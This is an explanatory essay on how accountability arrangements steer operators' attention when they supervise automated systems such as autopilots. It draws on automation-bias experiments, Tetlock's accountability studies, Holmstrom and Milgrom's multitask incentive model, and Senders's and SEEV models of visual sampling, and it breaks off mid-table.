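# How accountability arrangements direct operator attention in complex automated systems

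## What the operator of an automated system does, and what it means to be accountable

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a process while a person, the operator, sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline crews work this way when the autopilot is flying, and so do the people who run power stations, chemical plants and groups of drones. The operator usually has more to watch than anyone could. Employers and regulators therefore care where the operator looks, and they try to influence this partly through accountability, which is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone, usually with consequences.

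### The job of watching

The term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with managing people. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, compares the operator to a manager who gives staff general directions, leaves the details to them and gets summaries back. It describes the operator's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening to override it where necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

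The second pilot on an airliner has a harder version of the same job. At any moment, one pilot is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring". Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to airlines, *AC 120-71B* (2017), the pilot flying manages the flight path even when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring must watch the current and projected flight path and the aircraft's energy (roughly, its speed and height) at all times. The pilot monitoring also keeps up with instructions from air traffic control, watches the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary.

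Crews also monitor fuel, hydraulics, pressurisation, weather, weight and balance, and the condition of the other pilot, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014). They often do this while entering data or talking on the radio. The working group that wrote the guide, with members from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and US agencies, found monitoring so large a subject that it limited the guide to the flight path.

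Nobody can watch all of this at once. Sheridan and Hennessy attribute the problem to the systems' partial autonomy and their complexity. A supervisor cannot be aware of every event as it happens, and might be unable to take in everything relevant to a decision even when all the information is available. Operators therefore sample. The Flight Safety Foundation uses "sampling rate" for how often a pilot directs eyes and mind to each indicator, and attending to one indicator leaves less time for the others. The FAA notes that people have trouble sustaining vigilance, can do little multitasking, and struggle to keep looking for errors that rarely occur. Psychologists call the decline in detection of rare signals as time on watch increases the vigilance decrement. Lapses occur in quiet periods as well as busy ones, and pilots are often unaware that their monitoring has slipped.

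Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an experiment in which people supervised several Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and awareness of the situation were markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, even though the operators gave only high-level commands and steered nothing by hand. Studies of air traffic control found a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft. The number of vehicles an operator can supervise well surely depends on the task, and Cummings and colleagues warn that the results are narrow.

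Things can go badly wrong with far fewer items than that. In February 2009 the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 failed to notice that their aircraft had lost 50 knots of airspeed in 22 seconds, though airspeed is one of the most basic items a pilot monitors. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that inadequate monitoring or challenging played a part in 84 percent of the major airline accidents it attributed to crew error over a twelve-year period. That figure covers only flights that crashed, so it does not measure how often equally poor monitoring did no harm. Audits of airline operations fill part of the gap. Crews whom observers rated "poor" or "marginal" at monitoring and cross-checking mismanaged three times as many errors as crews rated "good" or "outstanding", though the same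 observers may well have judged both the monitoring and the handling of errors.

### Responsibility, authority and accountability

Supervisory control requires a distinction between responsibility, authority and accountability, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task gets done or an outcome reached. Authority is the power to carry out or stop an action in the system. Accountability concerns the explanation that somebody asks the operator for afterwards, or that the operator expects to be asked for.

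Suppose an airliner on approach drifts above the glidepath, the planned line of descent to the runway. The pilot monitoring is responsible for noticing this and calling "one dot high". If the pilot flying ignores two such calls in a row, the airline's procedures can give the pilot monitoring the authority to say "I have control", abandon the landing and go around for another try. If the call came late, an examiner may ask why, and the pilot monitoring is then accountable for the delay.

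An operator can have a duty to prevent an error without enough time to recognize it. The US Army's Patriot missile system has an automatic mode in which it fires unless the operator vetoes the launch within about 15 seconds. Cummings and colleagues judge that too short a time to tell false targets from real ones, or friend from foe. In the spring of 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The operators had a duty to stop wrong launches and the power to veto them, but very little time to use that power effectively.

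Accountability also comes in many forms, and "hold the operator accountable" leaves most of the details open. An accountability arrangement is the set of rules that fixes those details. A cashier's till makes a convenient example:

| Part of the arrangement | Example in a shop |
|---|---|
| Who answers | The cashier who had the till that afternoon |
| For what | Cash in the drawer that matches the recorded sales |
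| To whom | The shift manager |
| When | At closing time, every day |
| On what evidence | A count of the drawer, set against the till's printed record |
| With what consequence | A written warning after a second shortfall |

The manager can change any row on its own, and the cashier's behaviour may well change as a result. If four people share the till, a shortfall can't be traced to any one of them. If the count happens once a month, nobody will remember the afternoon when a shortfall occurred. If the count covers cash but not refunds to cards, a cashier short of time has a good reason to check the cash and skip the refunds.

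That last change alters the "for what" row and matters most for steering attention. Directed accountability means making an operator answerable for chosen metrics or subtasks so that the operator puts effort there. A subtask is one separable part of the job, such as navigation or checking engine gauges. The risk is displacement, which is the loss of effort on other subtasks when one subtask gets more.

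Aviation has working examples of both ideas. The Flight Safety Foundation's working group assumes that pilots will emphasise whatever they know examiners will evaluate. It therefore wants airlines to evaluate monitoring during initial training, recurrent training and line checks, in which an examiner watches a crew at work on an ordinary flight. Pilots are held accountable for their monitoring on those occasions, and the examiner's observations supply the evidence. Airlines also collect flight data, which can show that an aircraft left its path but not where the pilots were looking at the time.

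A required task can unintentionally displace monitoring. The FAA describes an airline that required its crews to make a passenger announcement when climbing or descending through 10,000 feet. The announcement took one pilot's attention off the flight when new radio frequencies and altitude clearances were likely to arrive. After reviewing its procedures and seeing the problem, the airline dropped the rule.

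### What goes wrong when a machine helps with the watching

If operators have too much to watch, an automated monitor can be added to alert them when something needs attention. This helps, but it also creates new errors.

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave automation bias its standard definition: errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Operators with this bias rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information themselves. They skip verification, which means checking an automated output against independent information before relying on it.

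The errors take two forms. An operator makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automation did not report it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter plainly shows a departure from the flight plan. An operator makes a commission error by following a wrong automated instruction despite contrary evidence. In an early simulator study that the paper cites, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

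In both cases, contrary evidence must be available to the operator. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when no instrument contradicts it has made a mistake, but Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias.

People also accuse operators of complacency too readily. Complacency means checking automation less often than a stated standard of good monitoring requires. Sampling always leaves gaps, so an operator who looks at a very reliable gauge once every few minutes may be dividing attention sensibly and still miss the one failure. If nobody set a standard beforehand, every miss looks like complacency afterwards.

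Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish between weak automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias, in which the operator knows about that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Holding operators accountable for checking a gauge might well correct the weak kind, but it looks much less promising for an operator who has already read the gauge and believes the computer instead.

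It can be hard to tell from an operator's actions whether they failed to check the other indicators or checked and discounted them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they knew the rule. The shutdowns alone don't show whether they broke it by not looking or by discounting what they saw.

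### A simulated flight with a fallible aid

In real cockpits, it is hard to tell how many missed events the automation causes, because people miss events without it too. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick therefore used a simple flight simulation that NASA had developed, which let them compare the same events with and without an automated aid. They published the study as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up in detail.

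The screen had four quarters. In the top right, the participant used a joystick to keep a symbol for the aircraft lined up with a moving circle. This tracking task never stopped and took the most constant attention. In the bottom right, a pink square moved slowly across a map, and each time it reached a coloured triangle (a waypoint), the participant had to press one button for red or another for blue, as if radioing in a position. The bottom left held a set of gauges. When one entered its red zone, the participant had to press the button for that gauge, or a reset button if three went red together. After ten seconds without a response, a gauge returned to normal and the participant could no longer respond to it.

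For half of the 80 students, the top left quarter displayed messages from the aid announcing each event and recommending what to do. The other half had no aid and relied on the map and gauges. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, but that all the other instruments were 100 percent accurate. These students therefore had every reason to trust a gauge when it disagreed with the aid.

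After two practice runs, each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The aid worked properly on 88 of them. It displayed nothing on six, where students could make an omission error, and gave a recommendation that the map or gauges contradicted on the other six, where they could make a commission error. Omissions were scored leniently, as any response, even pressing the wrong button, counted as having noticed the event.

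| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 3 percent of the same events. (Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent in her discussion, but her own average works out to 59 percent, which fits the 41 percent miss rate that Aviation Today gives for the published study.) The aided students also followed about two thirds of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

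The aid was still useful overall. Going by the differences between the rows of the table, users made about eleven more correct responses with the aid on the events where it worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. That net gain justifies keeping the aid on this task, but the overall score weights every event equally. In a cockpit or a power station, a person is there in large part to catch the events that the automation misses, and one of those can matter more than a hundred routine button presses.

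Asked afterwards, the aided students guessed that the aid had announced about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. They relied on it despite underestimating it, so blind faith does not explain the result very well. The attention they saved on the gauges did not improve their performance on the joystick task, where the two groups did about equally well, and both groups reported the same effort. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, with nothing at stake if a gauge stayed red, so the exact rates should not carry over to professionals. The comparison between the groups is still valid because both faced the same events.

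Students who agreed on the questionnaire that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and around 0.6 for commissions. They answered after the session, so some may have been explaining misses they already knew about. But if people stop watching because monitoring seems to be the machine's job, holding them accountable for it might get them to watch again. Skitka and colleagues later tested this idea in a five-group experiment on accountability. They had little earlier work to draw on because, as Wilkins points out in a thesis on the subject, most research on accountability has looked at people dealing with other people.

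Two questions are whether accountability can direct an operator's monitoring towards a chosen subtask, and what the other subtasks lose if it does. A third is how to choose that subtask. Skitka and her colleagues could have named the events to monitor in advance, because they had programmed the aid to miss them. The manager of an airline or a power station doesn't know in advance what the automation will miss, and has to work out which subtasks need a person before making anyone accountable for them.

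## The view that people watch what they must answer for

Psychologists have good evidence that people can examine a decision more carefully when they expect to justify it. An employer can use this to steer an operator's monitoring only if having to justify one part of the job draws effort to that part. The most fully developed argument for this more specific claim comes from economics.

### Tetlock's experiments

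The psychologist Philip Tetlock complained in the 1980s that laboratory studies of judgment took place in a "social vacuum", as Sluga recalls in *Hour of Judgment*. Nobody asked participants to defend their answers. Tetlock studied what happened to several well-known errors of judgment when participants expected to justify their answers.

Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, describes a 1983 experiment in which participants read the evidence from a murder trial. People in such studies tend to stick with their first impression, so the order of the evidence affects how guilty they think the defendant is. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict largely avoided this error, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did not. Accountability seems to have changed how people took in the evidence, because the late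 warning should also have worked if accountability only made them more careful about what they said. An employer would want the same effect on someone reading gauges.

Accountability reduced other errors as well. Readers of an essay usually assume that it reflects the writer's own opinions, even if the writer had no choice about which side to argue. In 1985 Tetlock found that accountable readers made more allowance for the writer's lack of choice. Two years later, Tetlock and Kim found that accountable participants were less overconfident in their predictions about other people's personalities.

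In other studies, accountability instead led people to say what their audience wanted to hear, or to defend more firmly a decision they had already made. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tried to produce all of these responses in a single experiment. They asked 325 participants for their thoughts on four political controversies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed that their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The experimenters described this person as liberal or as conservative, or gave no hint of their views. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half wrote them down afterwards.

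Coders then rated the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A passage scored 1 if it gave only one side of the argument and 3 if it recognised two competing considerations. It scored higher only if it also explained to some extent how the considerations fitted together.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before stating an opinion | Thoughts written after stating an opinion |
|---|---|---|
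| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants who had not yet committed themselves and did not know what their listener believed scored highest. They couldn't guess what the listener wanted to hear, so they tried to anticipate objections, which Tetlock and colleagues call pre-emptive self-criticism. Participants who knew their listener's views took the easier option of shifting towards them. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 among anonymous participants. Among people who had already stated an opinion, accountability made the written thoughts simpler and more one-sided, because they used the time to defend that opinion.

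Even in the best case the gain was only about half a point, which left the average participant roughly halfway between giving one side of the argument and acknowledging two. The experimenters also had no correct answer on capital punishment to compare responses with, as they would have for an engine fire, so they could show that people thought in more complex ways but not that they reached better conclusions.

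### When the prospect of questions helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability improves thinking. People think most carefully if, before forming an opinion, they learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate judgment, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached the judgment than about the result.

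Even under these conditions, accountability mainly corrects errors that come from inattention. An operator who doesn't know what normal hydraulic pressure looks like won't learn it from the prospect of an interview. Tetlock thought organisations rarely get the conditions right, and told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

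An airline can easily meet several of the conditions. It can announce before a flight that an examiner will ask about monitoring, and the examiner can be an experienced pilot with an obvious reason to ask. The requirement that the audience's views be unknown is harder to meet because, under directed accountability, operators know what their audience cares about.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, raise a similar problem for workplaces in general. In most of the experiments where people had to justify their methods, participants did not know what their evaluators would count as a good method, so they looked for the most defensible one. Employees usually know the approved procedure, so they may just follow it, even if it is a poor one.

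Conformity may be good enough for steering attention, though. If an examiner wants pilots to check the fuel every ten minutes and they conform, the airline gets the checks it asked for, but it may lose the pilots' own judgment about what else to check. An employer who wants broad, self-critical monitoring should therefore probably keep the questions unpredictable, but if the goal is to have operators check a particular gauge, the employer should name it.

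Conformity is more harmful when the audience prefers a particular answer. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting about advertising copy with professional staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. An operator whose manager hates delays could easily play down a worrying gauge reading in the same way.

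The wording of the demand may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "justify/defend your views" with asking them to help the questioner understand how they see things. The researchers suspect that such small changes in wording alter how people respond, but no one has fully studied the effects.

### From an expected question to a caught error

Accountability combines several pressures. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, take four from the 1999 review: someone is watching, others can trace the result to the person responsible, the person will have to give reasons, and consequences depend on an assessment. An employer can apply some without the others. For example, if nobody discusses cockpit recordings with the crew, the crew's actions are traceable but they don't have to explain them.

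The need to give reasons best explains how accountability might reduce automation bias. Suppose a cockpit display warns of a fire in the left engine, and the pilot expects an examiner to ask later, "How did you know it was on fire?" "The computer said so" is a weak answer. To have a better one, the pilot verifies the warning by checking the engine temperature and the other fire indicators before acting. If they all look normal, the pilot has evidence against the warning and may leave the engine running, avoiding a commission error.

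Omission errors are harder to prevent in this way because no alert prompts the pilot to prepare an answer. The pilot must expect questions about things the automation did not flag, and so keep reading the instruments when nothing seems wrong.

The evidence that accountability makes people search more widely is fairly good. Gill and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to justify their decisions used more laborious strategies and paid more attention to the evidence. Tetlock and Mellers's chapter on intelligence analysts, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), cites others in which accountable people took evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously, which is very close to what a pilot with automation bias fails to do.

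But a wider search doesn't always improve a decision. Tetlock and Mellers also cite research in which accountability made people more easily distracted by information that had little bearing on the answer. An operator who reads twenty gauges to be safe may give weight to several that are irrelevant. Searching also takes time, and the Patriot operators had only about 15 seconds to veto a launch.

The operator also has to have the expected question in mind before deciding. A pilot who has already shut down the engine is more like the participants who stated their opinions first, and may mostly respond to the prospect of an interview by finding reasons why the shutdown was correct. Strong automation bias is a problem even before the decision, because a pilot who has read the gauges and still believes the computer can sincerely cite its track record as a justification. In Skitka's flight simulation,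 the aid worked properly on 88 of 100 events, so that answer would have been respectable most of the time.

### Pointing accountability at one part of the job

If accountability makes operators try harder at everything, it soon runs into the limits of their attention. To address this, Wilkins, in a master's thesis at Arizona State University, proposed directed accountability, which focuses the operator's effort on "desired metrics". For a drone, these might concern navigation or reconnaissance. Designers would first have to find out where the system most needs a person.

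Wilkins did not test this view in the thesis. The experiment examined whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room, and Wilkins left directed accountability to future studies. Wilkins writes that earlier researchers asked only whether accountable people behaved differently, not whether anyone could direct that behaviour. This understates the work of Skitka and colleagues, whose five-group experiment made different groups answer for different parts of the job.

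Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most of the experiments are short. This matters for operators, who may sit at the same console for years, because an employer would gain little from an effect that faded after an hour.

The proposal gives less detail about the metrics that designers leave out. Operators who put extra effort into navigation might draw on spare capacity, in which case the employer gains and loses little, or they might watch the engine gauges less.

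### The economists' model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate their model with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers both possibilities. They argue that when a job has several tasks, incentive pay also serves to direct "the allocation of the agents' attention among their various duties".

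In the model, a worker chooses how much effort, tᵢ, to put into each of n tasks, at a personal cost of C(t₁, …, tₙ). The employer can't see effort directly. In the simplest version, it sees a signal for each task, xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is random error, and pays a wage of α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β. Here αᵢ is the reward for each extra unit of measured performance on task i, and β is the fixed part of the wage. For an operator, αᵢ could stand for anything that depends on the record, including a bonus or a better chance of avoiding a reprimand.

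The worker can't influence the random error or the fixed wage, so the worker's problem is to choose the efforts that maximise

α₁t₁ + … + αₙtₙ − C(t₁, …, tₙ).

A worker does best by adding effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. In symbols, αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ for every task that gets any effort. A task that the employer can't measure has an αᵢ of zero. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, as happens when the same person has to watch both.

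Suppose an operator checks navigation t₁ times an hour and the engine gauges t₂ times an hour. The system logs the navigation checks but has no record of the engine checks. Let the operator's cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂.

The term ½t₁t₂ makes the tasks substitutes. The last two terms mean that the operator would rather do some checking than none, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people may enjoy work up to a point. Setting the cost of one more check equal to its reward gives two equations:

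t₁ + ½t₂ − 6 = α₁ (navigation)

t₂ + ½t₁ − 6 = 0 (engine gauges)

The engine equation can be rewritten as t₂ = 6 − ½t₁, so every two extra navigation checks displace one engine check. Substituting this into the navigation equation gives t₁ = 4 + (4/3)α₁. The table shows the results for three levels of reward. The last column is based on the assumption that the checks are worth √t₁ + √t₂ to the employer, which makes the first few checks of each kind worth more than later ones.

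| Reward per navigation check (α₁) | Navigation checks an hour | Engine checks an hour | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 3.46 |

The reward shifts the operator's effort from the engine gauges to navigation. The operator also works harder, making 12 checks an hour instead of 8. A moderate reward leaves the employer slightly better off, before counting the extra effort, even though engine checks have halved. Doubling the reward leaves the employer worse off than offering none, though a manager who looked only at the log would see a steady improvement.

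Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best level of reward for navigation checks, α₁. In this example, with a perfectly accurate log, α₁ = B₁ − ½B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more navigation check and one more engine check. If an engine check is worth more than twice as much as a navigation check, the employer shouldn't reward navigation checks at all, however well the log records them. Errors in the log reduce the best reward further, since they make a cautious worker's pay depend on luck.

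Displacement is most severe when the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided, and so can move attention freely between tasks. Any reward for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners' contracts with builders seldom include rewards for finishing on time. Timeliness is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail are not.

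Displacement isn't inevitable, though. If a display lets the operator read the navigation and engine instruments in one glance, checking one may make it easier to check the other, and rewarding navigation checks would then increase engine checks too. An employer can also encourage a task by reducing the incentives for competing tasks, which is similar to what the airline did when it dropped its passenger announcement. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

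American schools provide some evidence from outside the model. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 imposed sanctions on schools whose pupils fell short of targets in reading and mathematics. Gill and colleagues report that many schools narrowed their curriculums to concentrate on those subjects and spent a growing share of class time preparing for the tests, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would have expected. Most field studies nevertheless found high-stakes testing had positive effects in at least some schools, grades and subjects. The comparison with operators is limited because schools had months to rearrange their timetables, while an operator may have seconds to shift attention.

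The model assumes that pay rises linearly with measured performance, that the random errors follow a normal distribution, and that the worker knows how burdensome each kind of effort is, then chooses a level of effort and keeps to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the model best suits piece rates and commissions over a period such as a month or a quarter, a setting fairly different from that of a pilot choosing where to look next.

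The log in the example also records genuine checks, but people can sometimes improve a measure without doing the work behind it. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady earnings growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, which hurt the company as a whole. An operator could likewise open the navigation page twelve times an hour without reading it.

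The assumption that workers can put their effort wherever they choose fits monitoring least well of all the view's assumptions. A flashing light attracts an operator's eyes whether or not anyone will ask about it later. Operators also need to check some instruments more often than others, because a reading that changes every few seconds goes out of date much sooner than one that changes once an hour.

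## The view that attention follows event rates and stakes within a limited budget

Researchers who model attention start from the fact that readings go out of date. In their account, an operator has limited time and looks where something has probably changed and where missing the change would matter. Accountability makes a miss matter more to the operator, so it should draw some looks to the gauge the operator is held accountable for. But everything else that makes a gauge worth looking at still competes for the operator's time, and extra looks at one gauge leave less time for the others.

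### Senders's dials

In experiments that John Senders published in 1964 and later gathered in a doctoral thesis, five people watched four dials and pressed a button whenever a pointer passed a set limit. The pointers moved unpredictably, some faster than others. Senders described each by its bandwidth, the highest frequency in its movement. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 hertz can swing back and forth about once every two seconds, while one with a bandwidth of 0.03 hertz takes at least half a minute.

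Senders borrowed a result from communications engineering, the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. To reconstruct a signal without losing information, an observer must take readings at a rate at least twice its bandwidth. The 0.48-hertz dial therefore needs 0.96 looks a second. If each look lasts 0.3 seconds, that one dial takes up 2 × 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.288 of the observer's time. In general, a dial with bandwidth W and looks of length D demands a share of time

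T = 2WD,

and a person can keep up with a panel only if the shares add up to no more than 1.

*On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) reports that people came close to this ideal with four dials, looking at each one at a rate of about 2.44 times its bandwidth. With six dials they fell well short. A replication with 86 participants found that looks per second followed the line 0.64W + 0.20, where W is the dial's bandwidth, almost the same as Senders had found. On that line, the fastest dial gets about 0.51 looks a second when 0.96 are required, and the slowest gets 0.22 when only 0.06 are required. Eisma and colleagues think the six-dial task was too demanding. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since reading all six dials at the required rate would take about 125 percent of the available time at the glance lengths in the replication.

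Senders knew that people don't look at fixed intervals, and compared the observer to someone reading beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls on the grass. The reader looks up sooner if the baby was last seen near the edge, was heading towards it, or is an active baby. The same holds for a dial. In an example from Eisma and colleagues, a fast pointer is at 70 degrees when the observer looks, and the limit is 100. By their formula, the chance that the pointer is over the limit is 3.6 percent a tenth of a second later, and peaks at about 24 percent nearly half a second after the look. Eye tracking in the replication confirmed that people favoured dials whose pointers were near the limit or moving fast. People who looked at the right dial at the right time also detected more limit crossings, with a correlation of 0.78.

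It is less clear that people learn how often each dial changes and plan their looks accordingly. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, had 33 students watch six dials, and in half the trials hid everything except the area around where the student was looking. Without peripheral vision, the students spread their looks almost evenly. The slope relating looks to bandwidth fell from 0.47 to 0.095, and they caught 31 percent of crossings instead of 47 percent. Much of what Senders attributed to expectation may therefore have been a response to movement seen in peripheral vision. The trials lasted only a minute and the dials changed places between them, so the students had little chance to learn. A pilot who has flown the same cockpit for years probably relies more on expectation. But an employer who wants operators to check a gauge that never visibly moves can't rely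 on peripheral vision to draw their attention to it.

### When a look is worth its cost

Senders's observers had nothing to do except watch dials. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan asked how often a supervisor should look if each look has a downside. The supervisor's knowledge of the system becomes less useful over time, so another look becomes worthwhile once the expected benefit of fresh information outweighs that downside. A supervisor who follows this principle will often look less frequently than the sampling theorem requires, because many small changes in a reading would not change what the supervisor does.

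A simple rule captures the idea and gives accountability a place in it. Let p be the chance that a fault has arisen since the last check, L the loss to the operator from missing it, A the penalty that accountability adds for the miss, and c the cost of checking. If a check always reveals the fault in time to prevent the loss, skipping it costs p(L + A) on average. The operator should therefore check when

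p(L + A) > c.

Suppose a machine develops a fault about once in 100 hours, so that p rises by 0.01 for every hour without a check. If c is 1 and L is 100, the operator checks once an hour. Adding a penalty of 100 raises this to twice an hour. If the manufacturer then makes the machine ten times as reliable, the operator checks every ten hours without the penalty and every five hours with it. The employer would have to raise the penalty to 900 to restore hourly checks. Accountability therefore has to be stronger for more reliable automation if operators are to check it equally often.

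Operators also weigh the penalty by how likely they think they are to face it. If they expect the employer to trace only one miss in ten, a penalty of 900 counts as 90. The other quantities are subjective too. The students in Skitka's flight simulation overestimated how often the aid would miss an event, but they had nothing at stake, so their L was close to zero.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used similar reasoning in 2000 to defend operators against the charge of complacency. They judge monitoring against the optimal rate of checking, which depends on how often faults occur and how much they matter, and is low for a machine that rarely fails. In Skitka's simulation, where gauges reset themselves after ten seconds, someone who glanced at them every 30 seconds would miss about two thirds of the unannounced events, but the number of misses could not show whether 30 seconds was too long.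 To establish complacency, an investigator needs a record of when the operator looked and an optimal rate to compare it with. Calculating that rate requires a value for L, and choosing that value is partly a judgement about what matters.

### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Each check a busy operator makes mainly takes time away from other checks. Suppose an operator has time for 12 checks an hour on three instruments, for navigation, engine and fuel. Faults are equally likely on each, and the operator regards them as equally serious. Under the rule, the operator always looks next at the instrument with the highest p(L + A). Because p grows with the time since the last look, each instrument gets checks in proportion to its L + A. The average delay before the operator spots a fault is half the time between checks. The table shows the effect of adding an employer penalty for missing navigation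 faults.

| Penalty for a missed navigation fault | Navigation checks an hour | Checks an hour on each other instrument | Average delay, navigation | Average delay, each other instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Equal to L | 6 | 3 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Three times L | 8 | 2 | 3.75 minutes | 15 minutes |

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the reward could also make the operator work harder, but here every extra navigation check replaces a check of another instrument. If a minute's delay does equal harm on all three instruments, the penalty increases the total harm. The three delays add up to 22.5 minutes without the penalty, 25 with the smaller one and 33.75 with the larger one.

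But suppose a minute's delay on navigation really does four times as much harm, and the operator hasn't taken this into account. With each navigation minute counted four times, the total falls from 45 to 40 under the smaller penalty but returns to 45 under the larger one. Directed accountability can therefore help when the operator has been dividing attention badly, but the employer has to know roughly how badly.

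### The SEEV model

Real displays also flash, and some are awkward to see. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined these influences with event rates and stakes in the SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into simulation software for designing cockpits. They give the likelihood that an operator looks at an area of interest, such as a window or a display, as

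P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V.

The capital letters on the right stand for properties of the display or its surroundings, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property influences the operator.

| Term | Meaning | How the software sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (S) | How conspicuous an event is | An analyst rates it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for flashing |
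| Effort (EF) | How far the operator must turn to look | The software divides the angle by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Expectancy (EX) | How often something changes there | An analyst picks none, low, moderate or high, which become 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1 |
| Value (V) | How much the information matters | An analyst rates the importance of each task and the relevance of each display to it |

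Expectancy is based on Senders's bandwidth but excludes changes that the operator can predict. An altimeter reading that falls at a steady rate during a controlled descent has an expectancy of zero, even though it is always changing.

The software calculates a display's value by multiplying the importance of each task by the display's relevance to that task and adding the results. In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and maintaining speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

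SEEV has no term for accountability, but value is the obvious place for it. Suppose an airline makes its pilots answer for speed and heading, and they come to treat the two tasks as equally important. With the relevance ratings unchanged, the values become:

| Area | Value with importances of 0.8 and 0.2 | Value with importances of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Front window | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Left window | 0.34 | 0.25 |
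| Primary flight display | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Navigation display | 0.08 | 0.20 |

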